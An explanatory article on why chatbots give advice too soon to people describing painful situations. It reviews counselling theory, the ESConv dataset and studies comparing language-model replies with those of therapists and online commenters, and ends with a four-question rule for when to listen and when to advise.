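# Advice and Empathy in Chatbot Replies: Why Language Models Rush to Solutions and How to Slow Them Down

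## What it means to give advice too soon

Premature advice is a suggestion or plan that a helper offers without being asked and before exploring the other person's situation and feelings. Counsellors have long tried to train beginners out of giving it. It now concerns software developers too, because many people describe painful situations to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These chatbots use large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write replies one fragment at a time.

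Suppose someone writes: "I lost my job last week and I haven't told my family. I still leave the house at eight every morning. I'm so ashamed."

A reply that gives only advice might read: "Tell your family tonight, before they hear it from somebody else. Then apply for unemployment benefits, update your CV and contact three former colleagues." A more polite version opens with a line of sympathy, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard. Here are some steps that might help," then gives six bullet points about budgeting, benefits, job sites, a daily routine, how to raise the subject at dinner and where to find a therapist. The reply could also be much shorter: "Leaving at eight every day so that nobody finds out sounds exhausting, and pretty lonely. What are you afraid would happen if they knew?"

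The advice-only reply isn't foolish, but it assumes a lot about the writer. "Tell your family tonight" is decent advice for a person with a kind spouse and six months' savings, but bad advice for someone whose father threw a brother out over the same thing, and either of them could have written that message. It also isn't clear whether the writer wants to tell the family, find a new job first, or just say it once to somebody.

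People often describe such replies as "jumping to solutions", a phrase that covers three separate faults. The first is wrong order, where the helper gives advice before any acknowledgement, meaning words that show they have noticed the person's feeling. The advice-only reply has this fault, since it never mentions the writer's shame. The second is wrong dose, where a token acknowledgement is followed by a great deal of advice. An example is "That sounds really hard", a stock phrase that would suit a failed exam or a stolen bicycle just as well, followed by six bullet points. The third is wrong timing, where the helper gives advice before exploration, the part of a supportive conversation spent finding out what happened, what it means to the person and what they want. The term "premature advice" properly refers to this third fault, which a warm opening does not fix.

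A reply can have one of these faults without the others. If the reply with the six bullet points opened with two tender paragraphs about shame and secrecy instead, its dose would be better but its timing would be just as bad, because the writer still wouldn't have had a chance to explain what there is to be afraid of. But if the writer has explained about the mortgage and the father-in-law over a dozen messages and now asks for help planning the talk, "That must be tough!" followed by fourteen numbered steps has a dose problem and no timing problem. Checking whether a model's replies open with sympathy will catch only wrong order, which recent models seldom get wrong. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports paraphrases of the person's situation in 95 to 100% of replies, and validation (telling someone that their feeling is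 understandable) in 89 to 96%, across GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and four Llama and Qwen models, all released between late 2023 and spring 2025.

The short reply with one question avoids all three faults, but the writer has to send another message before getting any practical help. This delay matters if the deadline for claiming benefits is tomorrow.

### Hill's stages and the ESConv dataset

Researchers who build supportive chatbots take much of their thinking about timing from Clara Hill, a psychologist who writes textbooks for trainee helpers. Hill's *Helping Skills* (2009) draws on client-centred, psychoanalytic and cognitive-behavioural theory to divide helping into exploration, insight and action. The helper first gets clients to look at their thoughts and feelings, then helps them understand the reasons for those thoughts and feelings, and finally helps them change something. Somebody who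 helped the job-loss writer in this way might first learn that the shame is mostly about a father who never missed a day's work, then consider with the writer why the father's opinion still matters so much, and only then discuss whom to tell. A plan made at the start would have treated the family as a whole and overlooked the father's part in the writer's shame.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) adapted the scheme for chatbots in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. They kept exploration and action but replaced insight with comforting, which they define as support through empathy and understanding. They made this change because leading people to insight usually means re-interpreting their behaviour and feelings, which is difficult and risky for a supporter without much experience. They also left out challenging, in which the helper points out discrepancies or irrational beliefs that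 the person hasn't seen or doesn't want to change.

They then built a dataset, ESConv (short for Emotion Support Conversation), so that models could learn from examples of decent support. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, played both help-seekers and supporters. The help-seekers discussed their own problems, about three quarters of which were current. The supporters first had to pass a tutorial on the stages, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. Before writing each message, a supporter chose a support strategy, meaning the kind of response it would be. After quality control the researchers had 1,053 conversations, 233 of them about a job crisis. Other accounts, including *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025), give the number as 1,300. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field, counted 330 citations of the dataset by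 June 2025.

ESConv has eight support strategies. The table below gives a possible reply to the job-loss message for each one, and the last column shows that strategy's share of the dataset's 14,855 supporter messages.

| Support strategy | What the supporter does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem, preferably in an open way | "What has this week been like?" | 20.9% |
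| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the person's account more concisely | "So nobody at home knows, and you've kept up the old routine." | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | Describes the person's feelings | "You sound ashamed, and worn out from hiding it." | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | "When I got laid off I hid it from my parents for a month." | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to strengths, encourages | "It took some courage to tell anyone at all." | 16.1% |
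| Providing suggestions | Proposes a change without giving orders | "Could you start with one person, maybe your sister?" | 15.6% |
| Information | Offers facts, resources or answers | "Benefit offices often set a deadline for claims." | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, and anything else | "I'm glad you wrote." | 18.1% |

Suggestions and information together make up more than a fifth of what these supporters wrote, so ESConv is no argument against advice as such. Liu and colleagues think that a supporter who only comforts may also fail, because the person leaves with no push towards doing anything. Their objection is to advice from someone who hasn't explored. A suggestion to go for a walk and relax can offend or even harm when it has nothing to do with the trouble at hand. (Self-disclosure is an awkward strategy for a chatbot, which has never lost a job.)

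The stages need not run in strict sequence. The researchers told their supporters to use them flexibly, and they did. Questions cluster early in the conversations and suggestions come later, while the share of reassurance stays roughly constant throughout. The most common run of three supporter messages was a question, then reassurance, then another question. In one example adapted from the dataset, a student is frustrated because school has closed without warning. The supporter asks one question, offers reassurance and a bit of self-disclosure, restates the frustration, and then suggests talking to parents or a close friend. Even with so little exploration, the student's distress fell from 5 to 2 on a five-point scale. So exploration only has to last long enough for the suggestion to fit. Hill has since replaced the stages with more fluid goals, still called exploration, insight and action,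 in the sixth edition of *Helping Skills*.

The fall in average distress across ESConv, from 4.04 to 2.14, proves little about timing, because the researchers used improvement as one of their criteria for keeping a conversation. Their small experiment with BlenderBot, a chat model from 2020, is more useful. They trained it on the dataset and compared two versions. One chose each strategy based on the conversation so far, and the other drew strategies at random, in the same overall proportions as the human supporters. Both therefore had roughly the same mix of questions, comfort and advice, but differed in when each came. Over 100 comparisons, people preferred the version that followed the conversation by 56 to 36, with the rest ties. They also found its suggestions more helpful by 48 to 27, though that gap passed only a loose test of significance. Random timing can bring questions too late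 as well as suggestions too early, so the result supports good timing in general more than it supports waiting. The researchers also used the smallest BlenderBot, which is far weaker than the chat models in use in 2026.

### The righting reflex

Motivational interviewing, another school of counselling, offers a similar warning, based on a theory about what happens when people argue. It helps people change by drawing out their own reasons for changing. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it, beginning with addiction treatment in the 1980s. In *Motivational Interviewing* (2013), they describe a "righting reflex", the helper's desire to fix what seems wrong with people and promptly set them on a better course. They attribute this reflex to the same kindness that draws people into the helping professions, not to arrogance.

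Miller and Rollnick argue against it because most people who need to make a change are ambivalent. They both want to and don't want to, and they have usually heard the arguments on each side. When a helper argues for change, the person tends to argue against it, in sentences that begin "Yes, but". Citing the psychologist Daryl Bem, Miller and Rollnick add that people learn what they think partly by hearing themselves talk, so a person who keeps defending the way things are becomes more attached to it. The job-loss writer is plausibly ambivalent in this way, wanting the secret over with and wanting nobody to know. Advice to tell the truth tonight invites the answer that Mum's blood pressure is bad and that a new job might turn up by Friday, and every such reason makes the writer a little more likely to leave at eight o'clock again.

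Miller and Rollnick use a training exercise to show the effect of giving advice too soon. One person talks about a change they have been putting off, while a partner explains why they should make it and how. Perhaps one in 20 people finds this helpful. Most feel some mix of annoyance, defensiveness, shame and powerlessness, and a few decide that they don't want to change after all. When the partner instead gives no advice, asks a few questions (why would you want to do this, how might you go about it) and sums up the answers, people tend to report that they felt understood and more able to act. The exercise is a teaching device, not a study, and the one in 20 figure is the trainers' impression.

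Records of real counselling sessions offer firmer but still limited evidence. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) classes offering solutions before reflecting on a client's feelings as clinically contraindicated, meaning that a clinician should avoid it. A reflection restates what someone said or implied, to show and check understanding. The researchers analysed 259 motivational interviewing conversations between humans, already graded as high or low in quality. In the high-quality conversations, therapists reflected the client's emotions 5.3 turns earlier and the client's needs 8.8 turns earlier than in the low-quality ones, and did less problem-solving overall. But the comparison includes no data on whether clients got better, and the grades presumably reward the techniques that motivational interviewing already teaches.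 The researchers also labelled the therapists' behaviour using a GPT-based classifier with middling accuracy. The figures are a fair description of what skilled practitioners do, but weaker evidence that it helps clients.

Helpers can still give advice. In *The Righting Reflex*, a video for the course provider Psychwire, Rollnick compares the reflex to a mother who takes over her child's puzzle, so that the child never learns to solve it, but he distinguishes giving advice skilfully from giving in to the automatic urge. *MI Four Tasks* (2024), a University at Buffalo handout on the method, recommends that practitioners ask permission before suggesting anything and find out what the person believes would help before offering their own solutions. Miller and Rollnick describe their method as guiding, which they place between directing people and merely following them, though they think following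 is sometimes right, for instance when a client arrives full of strong emotion. In the fourth edition of the book, Miller and Rollnick (2023) ask helpers to be modest about their wish to fix things. They also remark that sympathy can nudge a helper into the role of a fixer, which suggests that, at least in people, an "I'm so sorry" and a list of remedies may naturally occur together.

The idea needs some care when applied to chatbots instead of counsellors. The argument from ambivalence concerns changes that a person could make. Someone whose mother has just died may not be considering any change, and the reason to avoid quick advice is then simply that the helper doesn't yet understand the situation. The reflex is also a human urge, and a language model can produce similar replies without having that urge. For chatbots, the term therefore describes the replies without explaining what causes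 them.

### Instruction tuning, RLHF and system prompts

After its first round of training, a language model continues text and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given the job-loss message, it might write a second paragraph in the same person's voice, or a reply like a stranger's on a forum. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests paired with good answers until it responds as an assistant. The examples teach it what an answer should look like as well as what it should contain.

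In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several replies to the same message and people judge which is better. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the chat model so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. They usually add a penalty to keep the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point. Raters only have to recognise the reply they prefer, not write a good one, so the method is practical for qualities such as tone that are hard to spell out in advance.

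A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins, so a developer can change the model's replies by editing the text, without any training. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of the company's models in its own apps, includes a line about knowing when to focus on emotions or practicalities and another limiting Claude to one question per reply. It also instructs Claude to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. An older prompt, from a September 2025 copy of Anthropic's *system prompts*, ruled out lists in empathetic or advice-driven conversations unless the user asked for one. A model that obeyed this rule would not send the job-loss writer six bullet points, but it could still put the same six suggestions into a paragraph.

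## Deciding whether a message calls for listening or for advice

A developer can tell a model to hold back advice, but must first decide when that is right. Most of the useful evidence comes from research on people, particularly friends who tell each other their troubles.

### Comfort, then questions, then advice

In 2009 the communication researcher Bo Feng proposed that helpers offer emotional support first, then ask about the problem and analyze it, and then give advice. This order resembles Hill's stages, but Feng had ordinary friends in mind and measured only whether people think well of the advice and intend to take it.

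Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, tested the order on 572 American and 540 Chinese students. Each student read one transcript and imagined it as a conversation with a real friend, about either a failed exam or an underpaid part-time job. The friend always gave the same advice. The comfort and the questions came before it, after it or not at all, which made eleven different sequences. The students then rated the advice on seven-point scales, with these average scores:

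| | Before the advice | After the advice | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: quality of the advice | 5.74 | 5.49 | 5.15 |
| Emotional support: intention to follow it | 5.31 | 4.93 | 4.81 |
| Questions and analysis: quality of the advice | 5.76 | 5.15 | 5.21 |
| Questions and analysis: intention to follow it | 5.28 | 4.96 | 4.82 |

Late comfort still seemed to help somewhat, but late questions did not improve the perceived quality of the advice. Comfort followed by questions also scored higher than questions followed by comfort, at 6.11 versus 5.64 for intention to act and 5.68 versus 5.14 for quality. But the 5.68 for quality is slightly below the average for all the conversations that put comfort before advice, so the case for the exact order of comfort, questions, then advice rests mainly on the students' greater intention to act.

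Feng acknowledges that these differences are small. The advice was already good, the problems were fairly mild, and the person in the transcript said outright that they didn't know what to do. Feng suspects that the order matters more when the person hasn't asked for advice or when the problem is as serious as a job loss, but the experiment didn't test either case.

The evidence for asking questions first is weaker than for offering comfort. Feng's 2009 experiment, with European American participants, found no benefit from questions. A follow-up, *Explaining the Effectiveness of the Integrated Model of Advice-Giving in Supportive Interactions*, found that comfort works partly by protecting the recipient's wish for approval, and concluded that comfort plays the primary role in the sequence. Neither of the mechanisms it tested could explain the effect of questions.

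Such experiments might undervalue questions because the answers don't affect the advice. In one of the 2014 transcripts, the friend asks what the job normally pays and learns that the worker has already looked it up and earns less than the industry standard. The friend then recommends asking the boss for a raise, exactly as in the versions without questions. A real friend who heard different answers could have given different advice. Feng kept the advice fixed, which made for a clean comparison but meant that the questions could only change how the advice came across.

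Feng expected larger benefits among Americans because people in individualistic cultures are thought to value talk about feelings more. American students gave higher quality scores than Chinese students to advice that came with comfort (5.81 against 5.41) or with questions (5.77 against 5.37). However, they scored all the advice higher, and by a wider margin (5.72 against 5.25). Feng also found no significant difference between the two countries in the effect of comfort, and the two groups were equally willing to follow the advice. The Americans may have used the top of the scale more freely, which Feng mentions as a limitation. Feng's doctoral dissertation, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, had already tested the sequence on 431 American and 220 Chinese students and also found the two groups very similar. These results don't support giving a model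 one order for American users and another for Chinese users, though students at a few universities can't represent either country.

The finding about comfort also seems to hold in real conversations, which are better evidence than imagined ones. In *The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes* (2017), 228 people discussed a current problem with a friend. The quality of the friend's emotional support affected how polite the advice seemed, which in turn affected how people received it.

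### Advice that nobody asked for

Untrained people also rush to advise. Feng and Magen (2016), in *Relationship closeness predicts unsolicited advice giving in supportive interactions*, asked 117 students and 70 members of the public to name a close friend and a less close one. The participants then read eight complaints from these friends, none of which included a request for advice, and wrote what they would say in reply. When one friend hated a boring job but needed the money, a participant answered, "You should quit."

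About 70% of these first replies contained advice in both groups. Close friends got more advice than less close ones (76.5% against 64.7% among the students), which fits Miller and Rollnick's view that the urge to fix comes from kindness. The design probably inflates the figures, since participants couldn't get answers to any questions they wrote and so had little reason to wait before giving advice.

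Most of the research Feng and Magen review finds that unsolicited advice does worse than requested advice. Recipients tend to see it as unhelpful and resist it, and it may add to their stress or loneliness. In marriages, too much support predicts dissatisfaction better than too little does. Some studies, however, find that unrequested support can help people cope, especially when it is subtle. Culture also matters, since Russians offer unsolicited advice more often than European Americans do and are more likely to see advice as part of a supportive relationship.

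Unwanted advice can hurt even when it is correct. In *Managing the Moral Implications of Advice in Informal Interaction*, a study of phone calls between mothers and their young adult daughters, Shaw and Hepburn found that advice puts the recipient in an unwelcome position, because it implies that they know less than the adviser and may even be at fault. Someone who has hidden a job loss for a week and already feels ashamed might easily hear "tell your family tonight" as "you should have told them by now".

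Much of the trouble comes from misreading what the person wants. People who describe a problem may want sympathy, a listener, or to feel that someone else has been through the same thing, and Feng and Magen note that a helper who mistakes the description for a request for advice will offer the wrong kind of support. The type of problem is a clue. Goldsmith, who also studies communication, cites coping research suggesting that working on solutions helps when people can control the problem. A person has at least some control over a missed rent payment but none over a death, although a bereaved person may still need help with the funeral bill.

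The person's reaction to advice is another clue. *Paths of Resistance* (2016) examined 48 conversations between student friends in which the recipients were less satisfied with the advice than others in the same study. In some the recipient kept resisting, in some the adviser kept pressing, and in others the two disagreed about the problem itself. When a person replies "yes, but" a second time, a chatbot should probably stop refining its suggestion and go back to asking questions.

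More recently, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 American adults hold whole conversations in which they offered support to a language model playing somebody in distress, for instance over a lost job or a relative's cancer. About 22% of the participants' messages were what the researchers call misattuned, a category that covers unsolicited advice, dismissing the other person's feelings and turning the talk to oneself, so advice alone accounts for less than that.

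The 22% figure isn't directly comparable to the 70% from the earlier study. These participants knew that their task was to be empathic, they could ask questions, and some had already received coaching. They also wrote nearly six messages per conversation, so 22% still means more than one misattuned message per conversation on average. Together, the two studies suggest that people often advise early, but do so much less when their task is to listen and they have time to do it.

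People are also poor judges of how well they listen. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, participants said after 87% of conversations that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but a language model rated understanding that highly in only 9% of the same conversations. The habit of giving advice was quite easy to reduce, however. Two videos totaling a minute and a half reduced advice-giving by 0.56 standard deviations compared with no training, about as much as personal feedback from an AI coach (0.57). The videos and feedback together reduced it by 0.88.

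### Asking about the problem

A helper who holds back advice can still discuss the problem as well as offer comfort. *Support vs Advice & Holding Off Solutions*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, describes a "problem-oriented conversation", in which the listener asks about the problem out of curiosity and keeps any solutions to themselves for a while. This combines comfort's effort to understand with advice's attention to what is wrong. In the terms used for chatbots, it consists mostly of exploration.

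The essay gives several reasons to understand a problem before proposing solutions. People's first description of a problem is rarely the right one. A solution that looks obvious to the listener has usually occurred to the person too, and once both see the problem the same way, there may be no need to propose anything. Even someone who wants solutions gains little from a listener who starts offering them before understanding the problem in as much detail as they do.

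The question to the person who wrote about a job loss, "What are you afraid would happen if they knew?", is of this kind. It offers little comfort and no advice, but the person may see what to do next while typing the answer.

The approach can also go wrong. Someone who wants advice may find the questions baffling or look for a hidden suggestion in each one. The essay describes a person who complained that they couldn't see what the questioner was proposing. Persistent questions can also inflate a small problem. Enough of them about who does the washing-up can turn it into a "communication problem" that seems to call for a major intervention. And people who assume that anything they mention must then change will stop mentioning things. These are one writer's observations from a few conversations, not data. The helper can easily address the first problem by saying what the question is for: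 "I have a couple of ideas, but they depend on whether your wife knows about the debt. Does she?"

### When advice should come first

Sometimes the person can't wait through a round of questions. If somebody might come to harm, or a deadline is tonight, the chatbot should give the useful step first and ask its questions afterward.

When someone plainly asks for advice, a chatbot should also give it sooner, but not immediately. The people in Feng's transcripts had all but asked for advice, and students still rated it higher when comfort and questions came first. So the chatbot should shorten the comfort to a clause of acknowledgement, and ask a question first only if the answer would change the advice.

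Some models seem to do worst when a message involves danger, and their fault there isn't simply that they give too much advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) examined 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where strangers answer questions about relationships and vote on each other's answers. It compared four models' replies to each post with the highest-voted substantial comment. The models, all small or cheap to run, were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Mistral's Ministral 8B and DeepSeek v3.2, and they wrote their replies in January 2026.

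The models used warning-sign terms, such as "gaslighting" and "red flag", about as often as the commenters did, but were much less likely to recommend leaving. Van Nuenen measured this with a leave ratio, which counts words such as "leave" and "divorce" as a share of those words plus their opposites, such as "communicate" and "compromise". A ratio of 1 means that only words for leaving appeared. Van Nuenen also picked out 153 posts where at least 70% of the substantial comments leaned towards leaving. Most of these posts involved abuse, infidelity or threats to safety.

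| Source of the advice | Leave ratio, all 11,565 posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top community comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

van Nuenen concludes that the models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, however clear the case. The table only partly bears this out. Every model moved towards leaving on the high-consensus posts, by between 0.14 and 0.20. The community's own figure was bound to jump there, because van Nuenen chose those posts for their commenters' leave-oriented language.

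Better support comes from the 891 posts in which all four models classified the problem as harmful. Their average leave ratio on these posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the community, and only slightly above their 0.28 on posts where none of them detected harm. A failure to detect harm therefore can't explain the models' caution.

The community's advice is an imperfect benchmark, and van Nuenen doesn't treat it as a gold standard. Voters on Reddit reward certainty. Commenters hear one side of the story, never find out how their advice turned out, and can't check whether the person has anywhere to go. Commenters also knew that the poster had come to an advice forum, while the models saw only the post's text. When van Nuenen told the models to answer a sample of 500 posts as a commenter there would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%. Larger models might also behave differently.

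Even so, the results don't fully support the complaint that models advise too much. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had begun timing her trips to the grocery store. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration understandable, then suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. The top commenter called the behaviour controlling, told her she didn't need his permission to live her life, and urged her to start planning to leave.

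The model's reply makes many suggestions but gives her little direction. The suggestions all assume that she is staying, and a frank talk about boundaries could be risky with a man who times her shopping. She had already described the problem in detail, so the main fault wasn't that the advice came too early. A developer who noticed only how much advice the model gave might instruct it to suggest less and ask more about feelings, which would remove the poor suggestions without supplying the plain statement she needed.

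### How much empathy a setting calls for

The same message can also call for different replies in different places. Wang and Juan (2026), in *Expecting Empathy*, studied 28,239 posts and their top-ranked replies from three Reddit communities, on careers, business and personal finance. They sorted the posts into plain questions, emotional disclosures, and a mixed type they call "decision support under stress". An example of the mixed type is a person with a family to feed who can't sleep over a choice between a stable, soul-crushing job and an exciting, risky one.

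The language model Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply's empathy from 0 to 3 and estimated how much of the reply was practical. People who answered someone stressed with a decision to make added some sympathy but kept nearly all of the advice. Their replies showed about as much empathy as replies to pure disclosures (0.47 and 0.48, against 0.24 for plain questions), but 83% of their content was practical.

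Replies showed little empathy everywhere, and about 61% of those to stressed people facing a decision showed none. The community also made a large difference. A stressed post on the finance forum drew less empathy (0.24) than a plain question on the careers forum (0.39). The highest-voted replies were a little less empathic than the lowest-voted ones, but this link was very weak and reversed slightly once Wang and Juan allowed for reply length, so it isn't a reason to cut sympathy.

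A top-ranked reply shows what a community's voters endorse. The frightened poster may have wanted something else, and nobody asked. The study is therefore better evidence of a community's customs than of posters' needs. But users learn those customs, and opening a budgeting app already suggests something about what a person wants. A sentence of sympathy followed by figures would suit that person, though the same reply might feel dismissive in a companionship app.

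### A decision rule

Four questions cover most of what this research suggests a helper should check before replying. The studies tested some of the reasoning behind these questions, mostly on people, but never tested all four together, so the questions are a starting point for developers to test.

1. **How urgent is it?** If someone could come to harm, or lose something they can't get back, before the next message, the most important step goes first and in plain words. This overrides the other three questions.
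2. **What did the person ask for?** A plain request gets an answer. "I just need to vent" gets no advice. A story with no request in it isn't a request, though the setting may be a hint.
3. **How much does the helper know?** If two people who need opposite advice could have written the same message, the helper should ask the question that would tell them apart.
4. **What has the person tried?** The obvious suggestion has usually occurred to them, so the helper should find out before making it, and should never repeat something they have already ruled out.

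Here is the rule applied to four short messages.

| Message | What the four questions turn up | A fitting first reply |
|---|---|---|
| "My sister hasn't spoken to me since Dad's funeral." | No urgency, no request, and almost nothing about the cause or what the writer has tried | "Losing your dad and then hearing nothing from her sounds very lonely. What do you think is behind it?" |
| "My landlord is evicting me. The court form is due at five today and I can't stop crying." | A deadline within hours | "Let's get the form in before five and talk about the rest afterwards. Which part are you stuck on?" |
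| "My manager took credit for my work again. I've spoken to him twice and to HR. How do I word an email to his boss?" | A plain request, a clear situation, and two remedies that have failed | "That must be infuriating after three conversations about it. Here's a draft," followed by the email |
| "My boyfriend goes through my phone, and last night he blocked the door so I couldn't leave. Am I overreacting?" | Possible danger, and a direct question | "No, you're not overreacting. He stopped you from leaving, and that's dangerous. Are you safe right now?" |

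A small change can make it harder to tell whether a message calls for listening or for advice. Suppose the first writer had added, "Should I just turn up at her house?" The writer is now plainly asking for advice, but the helper still doesn't know why the sister went quiet. A conditional answer gives advice without assuming the reason: "If she's angry about something that happened between you, turning up might feel like pressure. If she's shut herself away with her grief, it might be a relief. Which sounds closer?" The writer can use this advice even if they never reply.

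The last message needs the most care. The reply should go on to say that she can call the emergency number if he might hurt her, and that a domestic abuse helpline can help her plan. It should be as plain as the Reddit commenters were about what the boyfriend did, but it shouldn't order her to leave tonight, because the helper doesn't know whether she has money, children or somewhere to stay, and leaving can itself provoke violence. It should also suggest calling from another phone, since he goes through hers and may read the chat.

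## How often models advise too soon in longer conversations

A single reply rarely shows whether a model advises too soon, because the model may open with a question and then give a lot of advice in its next message, or drop an early suggestion once the person explains more. Four studies published between 2024 and September 2026 therefore tested models in conversations of several messages. Most of the models gave more advice than human therapists did, or gave it before exploring the problem. The frequency ranged from less than once per conversation to nearly every reply, depending on the model, its instructions and what the researchers counted.

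### Models told to act as therapists

The oldest of these studies is also the most detailed, though its models are now outdated. Chiu and colleagues found less problem-solving in high-quality counselling sessions than in low-quality ones. They used the same 259 transcripts to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier. In a system prompt, they told each model to act as a professional therapist and keep a conversational style.

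The researchers tested the models in two ways. In one, they gave the model a real transcript up to the end of a client's turn and had it write the therapist's next reply, repeating this for every client turn. In the other, the model held a whole conversation of up to 20 turns, with GPT-4 playing a client based on a real transcript. The second method lets the model set the pace, which a human therapist has already done in the real transcripts, but the client's replies are simulated.

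A GPT-based classifier then checked every therapist message for 13 behaviours, including "problem-solving" (discussing concrete solutions) and "planning" (building a specific plan of action). A message could contain more than one. The table shows the share of messages that contained each of five behaviours across both kinds of test combined.

| Behaviour | High-quality therapists | Low-quality therapists | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B |
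|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 21.2% | 30.5% | 57.8% | 49.2% | 45.8% | 34.4% |
| Planning | 16.9% | 17.2% | 57.1% | 42.6% | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Questions about experiences | 48.9% | 39.1% | 29.8% | 29.9% | 48.2% | 40.7% |
| Questions about emotions | 13.3% | 10.1% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| Reflections of emotions | 14.6% | 6.3% | 13.8% | 19.4% | 14.9% | 14.4% |

Chiu and colleagues take the midpoint of the two human groups as the average therapist, who did some problem-solving in 25.9% of messages. GPT-4's rate was 31.9 percentage points higher, GPT-3.5's about 23, the larger Llama's 19.9 and the smaller Llama's 8.5. All four models also did more problem-solving than the low-quality therapists. When the client had just shared a negative emotion, GPT-4's rate was still 18.1 points above the average therapist's, GPT-3.5's 16.6 and the larger Llama's 14.2.

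All four models still reflected clients' emotions more often than the average therapist, and at least about as often as good therapists. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 almost never asked about emotions. They told clients what the clients seemed to feel, and seldom checked whether that was right.

GPT-4 did more problem-solving than the therapists partly because it used more behaviours in each message. Adding up the shares for all 13 behaviours gives about 3.4 per message for GPT-4, compared with 2.1 for the average therapist. Problem-solving and planning together also made up a larger share of GPT-4's behaviours, about a third compared with a fifth for the therapists.

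GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama began planning 1.8 to 3.2 turns earlier than the average therapist. All four models also began problem-solving earlier, by 1.8 to 2.9 turns, when they ran the whole conversation, but not when they added single replies to real transcripts. With both kinds of test combined, no model began problem-solving significantly earlier than the therapists.

The next table compares the average turn at which each behaviour first appeared in human sessions and in the conversations GPT-4 ran by itself.

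| First appearance of | High-quality therapists | Low-quality therapists | GPT-4, whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about experiences | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Reflections of needs | 4.4 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Reflections of emotions | 5.2 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Problem-solving | 8.7 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Planning | 11.5 | 12.4 | 7.5 |

(These figures come from the paper's supplement, which shows smaller gaps between the two human groups than its main text does.)

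GPT-4 seems to cut exploration short rather than skip it, since it asked questions and reflected emotions before proposing solutions, as the good therapists did. On average, the good therapists first proposed a solution 3.5 turns after first reflecting an emotion, while GPT-4 did so less than one turn after. The 20-turn limit may exaggerate how quickly GPT-4 moved to solutions, because the average leaves out any that would have come later.

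These findings depend on an imperfect classifier, which scored 57.7% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and counts each of the 13 behaviours equally. Random guessing scored 14.1%. The same classifier judged humans and models, so many of its errors should affect both similarly, but it might recognise a solution more readily in a model's tidy prose than in transcribed speech. A simple word count gives the findings some support, since the models also used more words related to goals, problem-solving and planning. Chiu and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the analysis on 212 transcripts from several kinds of therapy.

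The researchers recorded which behaviours appeared, but not how skilfully the models carried them out. The results were also more mixed overall than for problem-solving alone. Across all the comparisons, about a third of GPT-4's results looked more like high-quality therapy, about a third looked more like low-quality therapy, and the rest were unclear. Adding one instruction to offer fewer solutions sharply reduced problem-solving in three of the four models.

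### Therapists and chatbots answering the same messages

Most people who confide in a chatbot don't first tell it to act as a therapist. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary use by sending the same messages to 17 licensed therapists and seven public chatbots. They used the May 2024 versions of ChatGPT with GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, the companion apps Replika and Pi, and the character apps Character.ai and Chai.

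The researchers wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each. In one, a person wants to be with a girlfriend against the family's wishes. In the other, a person describes depression and social anxiety and then reveals suicidal thoughts. The therapists typed their answers as if texting a real client. Two raters coded every reply from the therapists and chatbots, using an established list of therapeutic techniques. The table shows how many times, on average, each therapist or chatbot used a technique across both scenarios.

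| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for elaboration | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Expressions of sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Naming the person's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 |

The therapists asked for more detail about twice as often as they made suggestions, while the chatbots made about two suggestions for every request for detail. The chatbots named emotions as often as the therapists did and offered at least as much sympathy, so here too their shortfall was in exploration.

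Per thousand words, the chatbots made fewer suggestions than the therapists, about five compared with eight. They also asked for elaboration far less often, about twice compared with 17 times. Cutting the chatbots' replies to a quarter of their length, in line with the usual advice to make chatbots briefer, would probably remove many suggestions but wouldn't add any questions.

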